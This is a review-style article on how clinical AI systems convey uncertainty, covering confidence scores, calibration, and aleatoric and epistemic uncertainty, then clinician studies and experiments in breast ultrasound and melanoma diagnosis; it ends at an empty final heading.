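# Telling clinicians why an AI system is uncertain: confidence scores and explanations of ambiguity

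## What a confidence score says and what it leaves out

Clinical AI systems sort medical data into categories. One system labels a photograph of a mole "melanoma" or "benign"; another assigns a sleep stage to each 30-second stretch of an overnight recording of brain activity. Many of these systems also show a confidence score, such as "82% confident", which is meant to indicate how likely the label is to be right. A clinician can then accept the label, check it (by looking again, ordering a test or asking a colleague), or decide without it.

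A clinician can tell from a low score that the case is doubtful, but not why. The photograph may be blurred, a blood result may be missing, or the patient may be unlike anyone in the training data. The case may also be one on which experienced specialists would disagree. A small but growing body of research examines whether a system should show the clinician which of these reasons applies, and in what form.

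Clinicians themselves ask how certain a model is. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes a hospital that used more than ten years of CT scans to build a risk model for thymic tumours, which are rare growths in the chest. The radiologists' main question was how sure they could be about the model's prediction for a new patient, given that nobody could enlarge the dataset. The team found it hard to explain prediction uncertainty to its clinical colleagues.

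### Where the number comes from

Developers can produce confidence scores in several ways, which yield different quantities even when the screen shows them all as percentages.

The most common source of a confidence score is the class probability. A typical classifier gives every possible label a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the label with the largest weight. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), a report on a workshop of developers, lawyers and policymakers, notes that people often call this largest weight the model's confidence. It warns that in deep neural networks the weight corresponds poorly to the true probability, and that it is unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of dermatology systems, similarly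 warns that a tool can return an output that looks very reliable for a poor photograph, an uncommon lesion or an image from a new type of device.

Disagreement among models can also indicate uncertainty. Developers train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, each from a different random start or on a different resampling of the data, and measure how widely their predictions spread. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, illustrated this with two patients from a public heart-disease dataset. They trained a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) on each of 1,000 resampled versions of the data and used each model to estimate both patients' risk. One patient had a mean risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the other had a mean of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3. Kompa and colleagues would flag the second patient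 as needing more information before a decision, because that estimate was less stable. Based on class probability alone, the first patient would have seemed the more uncertain case, because 55% is closer to 50%.

Some systems instead run a separate calculation only to estimate uncertainty. It may measure how far a new image lies from the images used in training. Or it may use conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels rather than a single label and guarantees that the set contains the true label in, say, 95% of cases. A set that contains both "healthy" and "diseased" indicates doubt. The guarantee holds on average over all patients, but Kompa and colleagues stress that it cannot in general hold for a particular patient. They compare it to quoting the average five-year survival for a cancer when the patient wants a figure that accounts for her own clinical features.

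The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the method that generates a set of predictions and the measure that summarises the set as largely separate choices. An 82% on one product's screen may therefore mean something quite different from an 82% on another's, and a clinician who moves between hospitals cannot tell from the display.

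### Calibration

A confidence score, whatever its source, should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of the outputs scored at 80% should be correct. Developers can test calibration by grouping past outputs by score and checking what share of each group was correct.

If a calibrated system gives 100 outputs a confidence score of 80%, about 20 of them will be wrong. The clinician sees the same score in all 100 cases, so she can't tell from it which outputs are wrong or why. Some errors may occur because the patient moved during the scan, and others because the developers had few examples of the disease. Better calibration would not help, since the system is already calibrated.

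*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes calibration as a statement about groups of patients, and illustrates this with an extreme example. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a tool reports a 20% chance of disease for everyone, regardless of symptoms or scans. The tool is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

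The match also depends on the population. Humpherys and Jones imagine a breast imaging system that gives one examination a 70% chance of being "probably benign" and a 30% chance of falling in the next, more suspicious category. The developers built it using a population where the two categories occur in a ratio of 90 to 10. If a diagnostic clinic with a ratio of 60 to 40 installs the system unchanged, the correct figures for the same images are 28% and 72%. The more suspicious category is now the more likely one, but the system still displays 70% for "probably benign".

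A confidence score for the leading diagnosis also leaves out how the remaining probability is divided among the alternatives. Two patients may both receive the same benign label at 70%, with the remaining 30% on another harmless condition for one and on a usually fatal condition for the other. If the illustrative outcome risks are 1% for the leading diagnosis, 2% for the harmless alternative and 90% for the dangerous one, the patients' overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%. The same paper gives the example of a patient with chest discomfort whose leading diagnosis is acid reflux at 52%, while acute coronary syndrome, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta together account for 30%. Weighting each diagnosis by its danger gives a 5.6% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, compared with 0.1% for a patient who actually has reflux.

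The system can fix this last omission by displaying the full list of probabilities, or the risk computed from it, but the list would still not show why the system is uncertain.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case or its data, such as measurement noise or overlap between two classes, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example because its training data lacked a certain kind of patient, and more relevant data would reduce it.

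The standard way to put numbers on the two starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For labels *c* with probabilities *p<sub>c</sub>*,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c .$$

With two labels, the entropy is 0 bits when one label has 100%, and 1 bit, its maximum, when each has 50%. For an ensemble of *M* models whose individual predictions are *p<sub>m</sub>* and whose average prediction is *p̄*, the decomposition that Gillis and Trappenberg set out is

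$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{mutual information}.$$

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The mean entropy of the individual models in the ensemble represents the aleatoric part, which is high when each model's own prediction is uncertain. The mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model represents the epistemic part, which is high when the models' predictions disagree.

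Two models and two labels are enough to show what an average hides.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average shown | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models undecided | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both models certain, in opposite directions | 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The clinician sees 50% whether both models give a probability of 50% or one gives 0% and the other 100%. In the first case, both predictions suggest that the data do not settle the question, and training more models on more patients would change little. In the second, each model has learned a firm rule. At least one of these rules is wrong for this patient, and more training data could show which.

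The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less solid than the arithmetic suggests, which weakens the case for displaying the two separately. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, still describes the entropy decomposition as standard practice, but also lists alternatives that researchers have proposed in response to criticism. Much of that criticism goes back to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), which questioned both measures and the practice of adding them up. One weakness appears if the two models in the example instead give 70/30 and 30/70. The average is again 50/50, with a total of 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is 0.88 bits. Only 0.12 bits therefore count as epistemic, although the models favour opposite labels and would lead to different care for the patient.

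Researchers also define epistemic uncertainty in conflicting ways. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one of which puts the probability of an event at 0 and the other at 1. Epistemic uncertainty is maximal here if it is defined as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it is defined by the number of models still possible, since training has ruled out all but two. The paper also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were almost perfectly aligned, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A screen with one bar for each would then mostly show the same information twice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) similarly concludes that the entropy-based quantities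 can be poor estimators of what people take them to measure, though they remain useful for deciding which data to collect next.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same doubt can count as either, depending on the type of model and the inputs it receives. Suppose a system reads a chest X-ray without access to a blood result that would settle the diagnosis. Relative to the X-ray alone, the doubt is aleatoric, and training on more X-rays would not remove it, but the clinician can remove it by ordering the blood test.

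### One score, three patients

Consider three breathless patients for whom such a system returns the same output, "pneumonia, 60%". The main alternative is heart failure.

One patient's record contains every relevant test. The X-ray shows a patchy shadow low in one lung, which suggests pneumonia, but also an enlarged heart and fluid at the base of both lungs, which suggest heart failure. The blood results are borderline. Competent specialists would reasonably disagree about the diagnosis. A sensible response is to get a second opinion, and perhaps to treat both conditions while monitoring the patient.

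Another patient has not had the blood test for natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises in heart failure. Here the response is to order the test. A colleague's opinion would add little, because the colleague would be missing the same result.

The remaining patient's X-ray comes from a type of portable machine that is not in the training data. The developers established what 60% means using images from other machines, so there is no evidence that it means the same for this image. The clinician does best to ignore the score, read the film unaided, and tell whoever maintains the system. Kompa and colleagues argue that a good uncertainty estimate should rise for inputs like this, and give the example of a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. A plain class probability is not guaranteed to reflect that an input is unfamiliar, and for this image it could as easily have been 95%.

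Some evidence suggests that clinicians want systems to respond differently to these situations. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing rights about AI agents that would prescribe on their own. They presented matched descriptions of a case that was ambiguous in itself and a case unlike those the agent had learned from. Respondents preferred a summary of the competing options for the ambiguous case, but leaned towards having the system withhold its recommendation for the unfamiliar one. *Before the Clinic* (2025) makes a similar distinction on design grounds, pairing ambiguity with further evaluation and a limitation of the model with abstention.

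The survey measured the stated preferences of people who answered a request on an email list, and it asked about an imagined product. Its descriptions also included the cause of the uncertainty, which a working system would have to identify itself. Estimates that correlate at 0.8 or more are a weak basis for doing so. The survey does support the narrower point that clinicians who know the cause do not want the same display for every kind of uncertainty.

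### Explaining the answer and explaining the doubt

An explanation attached to a clinical AI output can be about several things, and the literature often runs them together.

A *prediction explanation* is an account of why the system gave its answer. For the pneumonia output, it might be a heat map that highlights the patchy shadow, or a feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The explanation need not reflect uncertainty, so the heat map could look the same whether the system's confidence is 60% or 99%.

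An *uncertainty explanation* is an account of what makes the system uncertain, such as "no natriuretic peptide result is available" or "this image comes from a machine not represented in training." Some methods trace the uncertainty to single features of the patient's record. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes one such method, starting from the observation that ordinary uncertainty estimates do not identify any source.

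An *ambiguity explanation* is one type within that class. It states, in clinical terms, which readings a case supports and the evidence for each. For example, the patchy shadow supports pneumonia, while the enlarged heart and the fluid on both sides support heart failure. This kind of explanation makes sense only when the case is ambiguous, meaning it supports more than one defensible reading. It would be misleading for the patient on the unfamiliar machine, because it would present a gap in the system's coverage as a feature of the patient.

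*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that some professional uncertainty cannot be expressed in numbers at all. It distinguishes gaps in knowledge, which more information could fill, from "hermeneutic uncertainty", where people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. Its leading medical example is a physician who wonders whether to document possible domestic abuse, and it accepts that "70 percent likelihood of bacterial infection" is meaningful to report. The ambiguous X-ray falls between these two examples. A percentage could usefully report what share of specialists would call it pneumonia, but it would leave out their reasons, which are what a clinician can compare with the patient in front of her.

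### The proposal to join explanation and uncertainty, and the reply

Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, makes the general case for explaining uncertainty in medical AI. Methods that explain predictions do not show how reliable those predictions are, and methods that estimate uncertainty do not show where it comes from. Fan proposes combining them under the name Explainable Uncertainty Estimation. In Fan's view, a surgeon wants to know whether the uncertainty comes from too little data on patients of a certain kind, an artefact in the image, or variance within the model. Fan asks that explanations be clear, traceable (linking a score to a problem in the data) and actionable (suggesting a further test, a review or an alternative treatment), and that clinicians be involved in design.

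Fan's proposal starts from a taxonomy of medical uncertainty by Han and colleagues with three sources: incomplete knowledge, randomness in biological processes, and ambiguity, which Fan illustrates with radiologists who assess the same image differently. Fan then lists model uncertainty, noise, and inputs from outside the training distribution as the AI counterparts. None of these corresponds to ambiguity, so the proposal offers the least technical guidance on the type of doubt that clinicians settle by argument among themselves.

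The paper contains no system or experiment, and Fan acknowledges that researchers have no established framework for judging explanations of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly want language models' answers to include the competing possibilities, why the model is uncertain between them and what information would help. They require the listed possibilities to reflect the model's actual state, not just what tends to appear in texts about similar cases. The same requirement applies in medicine.

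Defenders of the plain number point out that a calibrated score takes a second to read and lets clinicians rank a morning's cases. It can also be used in other calculations. The 5.6% risk for the patient with chest discomfort came from multiplying probabilities by event rates, which can't be done with a paragraph about reflux and aortic tears. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions about medical images, proposes that an advisory tool show only recommendations whose confidence clears a threshold, which would spare clinicians the work of verifying weak ones. In sleep medicine, *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* instead used entropy to flag the uncertain stretches of a recording for expert review.

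Kompa and colleagues describe a threshold rule that assigns a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and α, a value between 0 and 1, to an abstention. The expected penalty for answering equals the probability of error, so the system should abstain whenever that probability exceeds α. With α at 0.3, an output of 60% carries a 40% chance of error, and all three breathless patients go to the clinician without a recommendation. If the scores are calibrated, the system needs no other information about a case to decide whether to abstain, but the score doesn't help the clinician choose between a second opinion, a blood test and an unaided reading of the film.

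A system can provide both a confidence score and an explanation of its uncertainty. LaRocco and colleagues ask for both, with a calibrated score to decide whether a case reaches a clinician and an account of the source of the uncertainty to decide what the clinician then sees. Kirchhof and colleagues would give numbers to other software and text to people. They expect people to decide better with text, but they offer little evidence for this, mainly user testimonies from another study about blind trust in high scores.

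The strongest advantage of a confidence score is that anyone with outcome data can check it. After about a hundred cases, a hospital can discover that its system is right only 65% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. There is no comparable test for an explanation of uncertainty. A system might attribute its uncertainty about an X-ray to the patient's enlarged heart when the true cause was an unfamiliar X-ray machine. Finding out whether the patient had pneumonia or heart failure would not reveal that mistake.

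## What clinicians ask to know about a system's uncertainty

Several research teams have asked clinicians what they want to know about a system's uncertainty, usually by showing them a sketch or prototype and recording their comments. Many clinicians want reasons for the uncertainty, but it is less clear whether they prefer reasons to a confidence score.

### Reading a band of uncertainty

Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that was not yet in clinical use. The model continuously estimates the probability of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes from heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. Each clinician saw three hand-drawn sketches of a patient's risk over time. One had a plain error band around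 the risk line, one used size to emphasise stretches of low uncertainty, and one used colour to emphasise stretches of high uncertainty.

All five clinicians preferred the plain band at first, because they could see "what the value is and what the error is". The team had predicted, in a plan registered before the interviews, that they would prefer the size-based version. When the conversation turned to treatment plans, the plain band mainly led the clinicians to discuss the risk score alone, while the size-based version led all five to discuss how risk and uncertainty related to each other, even though two of them found it unintuitive. They all distrusted the colour-based version, which reminded them of a faulty monitor.

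These clinicians could at least read an error band. The team recruited them from its hospital contacts, and only one reported no experience with model uncertainty. Hospital staff without that experience may find an error band much harder to read.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for planning nurses' shifts, built with input from an experienced planner. The prototype forecasts care demand and unplanned staff absences for the next 30 days. The researchers tested it with 16 staff at one hospital, of whom 12 were ward managers or assistant ward managers and four were registered nurses.

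Participants tried three versions of the forecast. The first showed only a line. The second added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value 95% of the time. The third also let them compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants then picked days that matched a description, such as those with the lowest care demand. The table gives their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if someone picks most of the right days and few wrong ones.

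| | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Highest staff absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Lowest uncertainty about care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Highest uncertainty about absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in own decision (out of 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

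Participants could read the forecast with or without the band, but most could not read the band. Its width shows the uncertainty, but participants often looked for its highest or lowest point. One chose a day because "the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there". Another asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?" Participants could use an information button to read that a wider band meant a less certain forecast, but people who had read this still made the mistake. Of 44 comments about the band or its explanation, 23 were negative, 16 neutral and 5 positive.

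Participants' confidence in their own decisions also fell by about a point when Rollwagen and colleagues added the band. The researchers treat this as a drawback. A planner who learns that a forecast is uncertain should be less confident, but so few participants read the band correctly that the fall looks more like confusion than a better sense of the risk. Confidence partly recovered in the version with past accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also always saw that version last, so they may have just become used to the display.

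### Asking for reasons

All five cardiac clinicians stressed that they needed to know which raw data led to a change in risk and which led to a change in uncertainty. They see the same vital signs the model receives and check its output against them. Four said they give a model less weight when they know of a problem with its data, such as when a lead has fallen off the patient or monitoring has only just begun.

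Harrigan and colleagues had predicted that none of the five clinicians would mention gaps in the data as a source of uncertainty, but all five did. The interview guide included a prompt to suggest possible sources of uncertainty, but no mention of gaps.

The paper concludes that calibration is not enough, and recommends displaying the sources of uncertainty prominently alongside the trend in risk. It also suggests that a model is trustworthy if it is uncertain when the clinician is. That standard is doubtful, because a warning is most valuable when the clinician is confident and wrong. None of the three sketches gave a reason for the uncertainty, so the clinicians were asking for something they had not tried.

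Nine of the 16 participants in the nurse-scheduling study wanted explanations of the forecasts. This count includes two kinds of request. One participant wanted to know why the system had chosen a particular date, which calls for an explanation of the prediction. Another wondered why the system could calculate absences exactly on some days but not on others, which calls for an explanation of the uncertainty.

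Rollwagen and colleagues recommend linking uncertain days to identifiable causes, such as seasonal effects or known staffing constraints. Their prototype could not do this because they made the bands by hand to suit the study's questions. A working system would first have to identify the causes.

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 radiologists, 20 of them still in training, from hospitals in one metropolitan area. They also wanted reasons, but mostly for the system's answer. They answered 30 questions, nearly all multiple choice, without seeing any system's output, so the survey could not show whether they would misread a score.

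When asked what makes a model explainable, 86% of the senior radiologists and 70% of the residents chose a focus on relevant image features. For heat maps, the figures were 79% and 65%. The use of standard reporting systems, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast images, was chosen by 86% of the senior radiologists but none of the residents. This difference may partly reflect how residents understood the option.

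The survey is good evidence that senior radiologists want explanations in their own clinical vocabulary. It is much weaker evidence about explanations of uncertainty, which it did not cover. Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider a model's confidence a major form of explanation when they designed the questionnaire.

### Asking for a number

The same radiologists did value confidence scores. When asked how they would evaluate a model's outputs, they ranked its task performance first, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. A common reason for wanting an explainable model was to express a degree of certainty in their own reports, which a calibrated score could also help them do.

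Intensive care staff have made similar requests. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and shows the three main factors behind each warning. Six participants wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. One doctor wanted "shades of confidence", such as a confidence interval, as well as the risk score. Seven participants wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional.

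In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a qualitative study of chest X-ray systems, radiologists considered both the heat map and the confidence level essential but differed on how much each mattered. One with 13 years of experience said, "I'm mainly interested in the heatmap; the confidence level is only a little." A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

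Clinicians may ask for whatever the display lacks. The nurse planners had a band and asked for reasons. Participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) had written arguments for a diagnosis but no information about how uncertain the prediction was. They said they might not be able to trust the explanations without it and would not use them in practice. A study that shows clinicians only a number or only reasons is therefore likely to find demand for the other.

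The survey of US prescribers by LaRocco and colleagues gave respondents something closer to a direct choice between formats. In the ambiguous case, 71.0% of respondents chose the summary of competing drugs with a relative confidence value for each. In the unfamiliar case, only 36.9% chose the summary, while 46.9% wanted the patient's clinical data alone.

One of the other answers, a single recommendation marked as low confidence, was the closest to a plain confidence score. All the other answers together, including "unsure", drew only about 14% of respondents in the first case and 16% in the second. However, the popular summary combined a list of options with numbers, and no answer offered the list without them, so the survey can't show which part respondents valued.

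### What they would do with the information

All of the cardiac clinicians would first reassess a patient whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the prediction. "When the trend is changing you'd always need to verify", one explained. This makes sense when checking only takes a walk to the bedside and the patient could die if an arrest is missed. The reason for the uncertainty could still affect what they do when they get there, such as whether they look for a loose lead.

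The nurse planners often had no use in mind for the uncertainty information. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said "it's not much use to me if the program says that it's uncertain", but also said high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest building such advice into the display. One participant thought the uncertainty display would mainly help people new to planning.

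Ketabi and colleagues asked what radiologists would do if a model contradicted their diagnosis. Sixteen residents and ten senior radiologists said they would analyse its explanations. Many of the senior radiologists said they would also consult colleagues or the literature, and only three respondents said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. These answers describe good practice, but good practice is easy to choose in a multiple-choice question, and radiologists with a full list of scans to read may not follow it.

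### Stated preference and performance

The nurse-scheduling study provides a rare comparison of what participants said about explanations with what they did. In a second task, the prototype suggested six changes to a shift plan, either with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eleven of the 16 participants found the reasons meaningful and useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the suggestions. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions was almost the same either way.

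This comparison is limited because the reasons explained the advice, not the system's uncertainty. With 16 participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect. It counted how many suggestions planners accepted but didn't assess whether they accepted the right ones. The total could have stayed the same even if the reasons led planners to accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones.

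Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. When the reasons were present, the average share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%, while the share spent on the advice rose. The absolute time spent on the plan did not reliably change, so its smaller share may only reflect the extra text on the screen. Rollwagen and colleagues instead infer that participants used the reasons as a substitute for checking the plan, which would be worrying.

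Clinicians' stated preferences can also conflict. In the radiologist survey, 42 of 46 respondents called explainability a prerequisite for trust, but most also said that a model without it could have a place in their workflow if it consistently matched radiologists' performance. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, radiology residents used a system that graded the severity of lung disease on chest X-rays. They rated its explanation map an average of 5 out of 7 for building trust, but most said they had mainly looked at the grade and its confidence value, and only one had focused on the map.

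Clinicians may also misunderstand an explanation and still like it. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, which collected surgeons' ratings of several displays, lists this possibility among its limitations. Unlike satisfaction ratings, questions with right and wrong answers, such as those in the nurse-scheduling study, can reveal these misunderstandings.

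Nurse scheduling also differs from diagnosis. A planner works weeks ahead and can schedule spare staff in case a forecast is wrong, while a radiologist has to report on a particular patient. The planners' forecasts showed quantities changing over time, with uncertainty drawn as the width of a band. A diagnostic system usually attaches a single percentage to a label, so there is no peak to look for and misread. The planners' difficulty with bands is therefore poor evidence that clinicians would misunderstand "82% confident". Their question about what to do with the uncertainty applies more directly, because clinicians can't tell that from a percentage alone either.

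## Experiments that showed clinicians a confidence score

Interviews and surveys record what clinicians want from a confidence score, but researchers have to show clinicians the score as they work through cases to learn how it affects their decisions. Several teams have done this. Most also changed other parts of the display, so the effect of the score is hard to isolate.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

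These experiments measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much a clinician says she trusts the system, usually on a rating scale. Agreement is how far she accepts the system's answers, measured by a rating or by how often her own answers match them. Accuracy is how often her answers match the true diagnosis.

When a system labels moles as either benign or malignant, a clinician who rejects a wrong label ends up with the right one.

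| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Rejects some labels of both kinds | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Spots most of the errors | 78 | 2 | 80% | 96% |

The clinician who accepts every label agrees with the system far more often than the one who rejects some correct and some incorrect labels, but is no more accurate. The clinician who spots most of the errors agrees with the system only as often as the second clinician, but is much more accurate. A confidence score should help clinicians spot errors by drawing their attention to the labels most likely to be wrong. Higher average trust or agreement does not show that the score has helped them do this.

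Clinicians can make more accurate judgments with a tool they trust less. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 telehealth providers judged from a short case description and a photograph whether a patient had strep throat. They judged four cases with the Centor Score, an established checklist of signs and symptoms, and then four others with a mocked-up AI prediction. They were more accurate with the AI and agreed with it more often than with the checklist, but they trusted it less and asked for more in-person tests.

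Gomez and colleagues made the AI's prediction correct in every case, so agreeing with it was always right and the experiment could not detect overreliance. One group saw the system's overall performance figures, such as its sensitivity (the share of infected patients it detects), but no group saw a confidence score for individual cases.

### Low and high scores in breast ultrasound

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 US clinicians a confidence score for each case. About 60% of the clinicians were radiologists, and the rest were oncologists or other staff involved in breast cancer care. They classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in five stages of ten images each.

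The clinicians all went through the stages in the same order. They first worked without AI, then with only a label from the system. Next, the system added a probability for each of the three categories, then also marked the suspected location of the tumour, and finally distinguished areas of high and low confidence within that location. The system was 81% accurate.

For every image with AI support, participants rated their trust in the system and their agreement with its suggestion. They entered their own diagnosis if they disagreed. When a participant agreed, the researchers counted the system's label as that participant's diagnosis.

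Rezaeian and colleagues treated the largest of the three probabilities as the confidence score. They called it high if it was at least 90% and low otherwise, and compared both groups with the label-only stage, which had no score. The table gives the average for that stage and the estimated change from it. A change is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| | No score | Change with low score | Change with high score |
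|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.03 | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement | 3.22 | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
| Share of diagnoses correct | 0.738 | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |
| Time per image (unit not stated) | 0.260 | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |

When the score was low, clinicians trusted and agreed with the system slightly less and took about 50% longer. High scores made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that high scores "substantially increased trust".

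The abstract also claims that high scores led to overreliance and so reduced accuracy. This rests on a fall of 1.5 percentage points in correct diagnoses, which the paper reports as significant, while it reports a much larger fall of 8.7 points for low scores as not significant. An estimate and its p-value together imply how precise the estimate is, and for both results to be right, the estimate for low scores would have to be about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores. For the other three outcomes, the two estimates are about equally precise. They would be here too if the paper had swapped the two p-values by mistake, which seems the most likely explanation. In that case, accuracy fell significantly on images with low scores, and the experiment provides no evidence that high scores did any harm.

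The effects of low scores are also uncertain, because the images with low scores were probably harder. A radiologist who sees a blurred mass may hesitate and doubt the system's label even without a percentage next to it. In addition, the label-only stage always came before the stages with scores, and two of those stages added location marks. Randomly showing or hiding the score for the same image would separate the score's effect from the case's difficulty.

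Participants rated their stress and mental demand after each stage. Stress was 0.39 points higher in the stage that showed tumour location and probabilities than in the label-only stage (p = 0.015). It was 0.21 points higher in the stage that added only probabilities, which was not significant, and the same was true of the final stage. The paper's conclusion attributes the extra stress to the confidence score, but the location marks, or their combination with the score, are at least as plausible a cause. Mental demand did not change significantly.

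*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), a companion paper by the same team, also reports on 28 clinicians. In that study, more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnostic accuracy.

### Certainty in words for melanoma

An earlier melanoma study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), offers a partial check on case difficulty because its participants judged the same images with and without information about the system's certainty. The participants were 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each clinician diagnosed a set of 15 images as melanoma or nevus (a benign mole) three times, at least two weeks apart.

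The clinicians had no AI support in the first round and saw the system's label in the second. In the third they saw the label with an explanation, which named the features the system had detected and outlined them on the image. The explanation also expressed certainty in words, describing the evidence for a feature as "strong" if the system's calibrated score for that feature was above 0.7 and as "some" otherwise. Chanda and colleagues counted the system as certain about an image if it had strong evidence of at least one feature.

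In the second and third rounds, clinicians rated both their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the system's decision from 1 to 10.

| | System certain | System uncertain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own confidence, label only | 7.54 | 7.47 | 0.07 |
| Own confidence, label with explanation and certainty | 7.82 | 7.69 | 0.13 |
| Trust, label only | 6.74 | 6.67 | 0.07 |
| Trust, label with explanation and certainty | 6.95 | 6.96 | −0.01 |

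The 0.13-point difference in clinicians' own confidence is statistically significant (p = 0.039) but tiny on a ten-point scale. About half of it was already present in the round without certainty information, perhaps because the system tends to be uncertain about images that clinicians also find hard. The display might explain the remaining 0.06 points, but Chanda and colleagues do not report a test of whether the difference grew between the rounds, and each average is uncertain by about 0.1 points or more.

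Clinicians' confidence also rose on the images where the system was uncertain, from 7.47 to 7.69, although a warning on its own should have lowered it. But the third round also gave clinicians named features, outlines and a video on how to read them, and most participants were seeing the same lesions for the third time. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute effects only to the explanations as a whole.

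The certainty wording had no detectable effect on trust. Dermatologists may not have read "some evidence" as doubt about the diagnosis, because the phrase described a single feature. Trust depended far more on whether the clinician agreed with the system, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't. This suggests that a trust rating collected after each case largely reflects whether the clinician agreed with the system on that case.

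The title's claim about trust and confidence is correct, but the paper's headline figures make the gains look larger than they were. The paper reports that trust rose by 17.5% and clinicians' own confidence by 12.3% with the explanations, while the averages in its table rose by only about 3% to 4%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which gives extra weight to increases from a low starting point. For example, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as a 100% increase, but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only a 50% decrease.

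Clinicians' accuracy, averaged over melanomas and nevi, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the system's label. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, but this further gain was not significant. The explanation also raised agreement with the system from 77.1% to 79.5%. Agreement with its wrong labels rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance. The explanations and certainty wording made clinicians more confident and slightly more likely to agree with the system, but not measurably better at telling melanomas from nevi.

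### Ratings of helpfulness and trust

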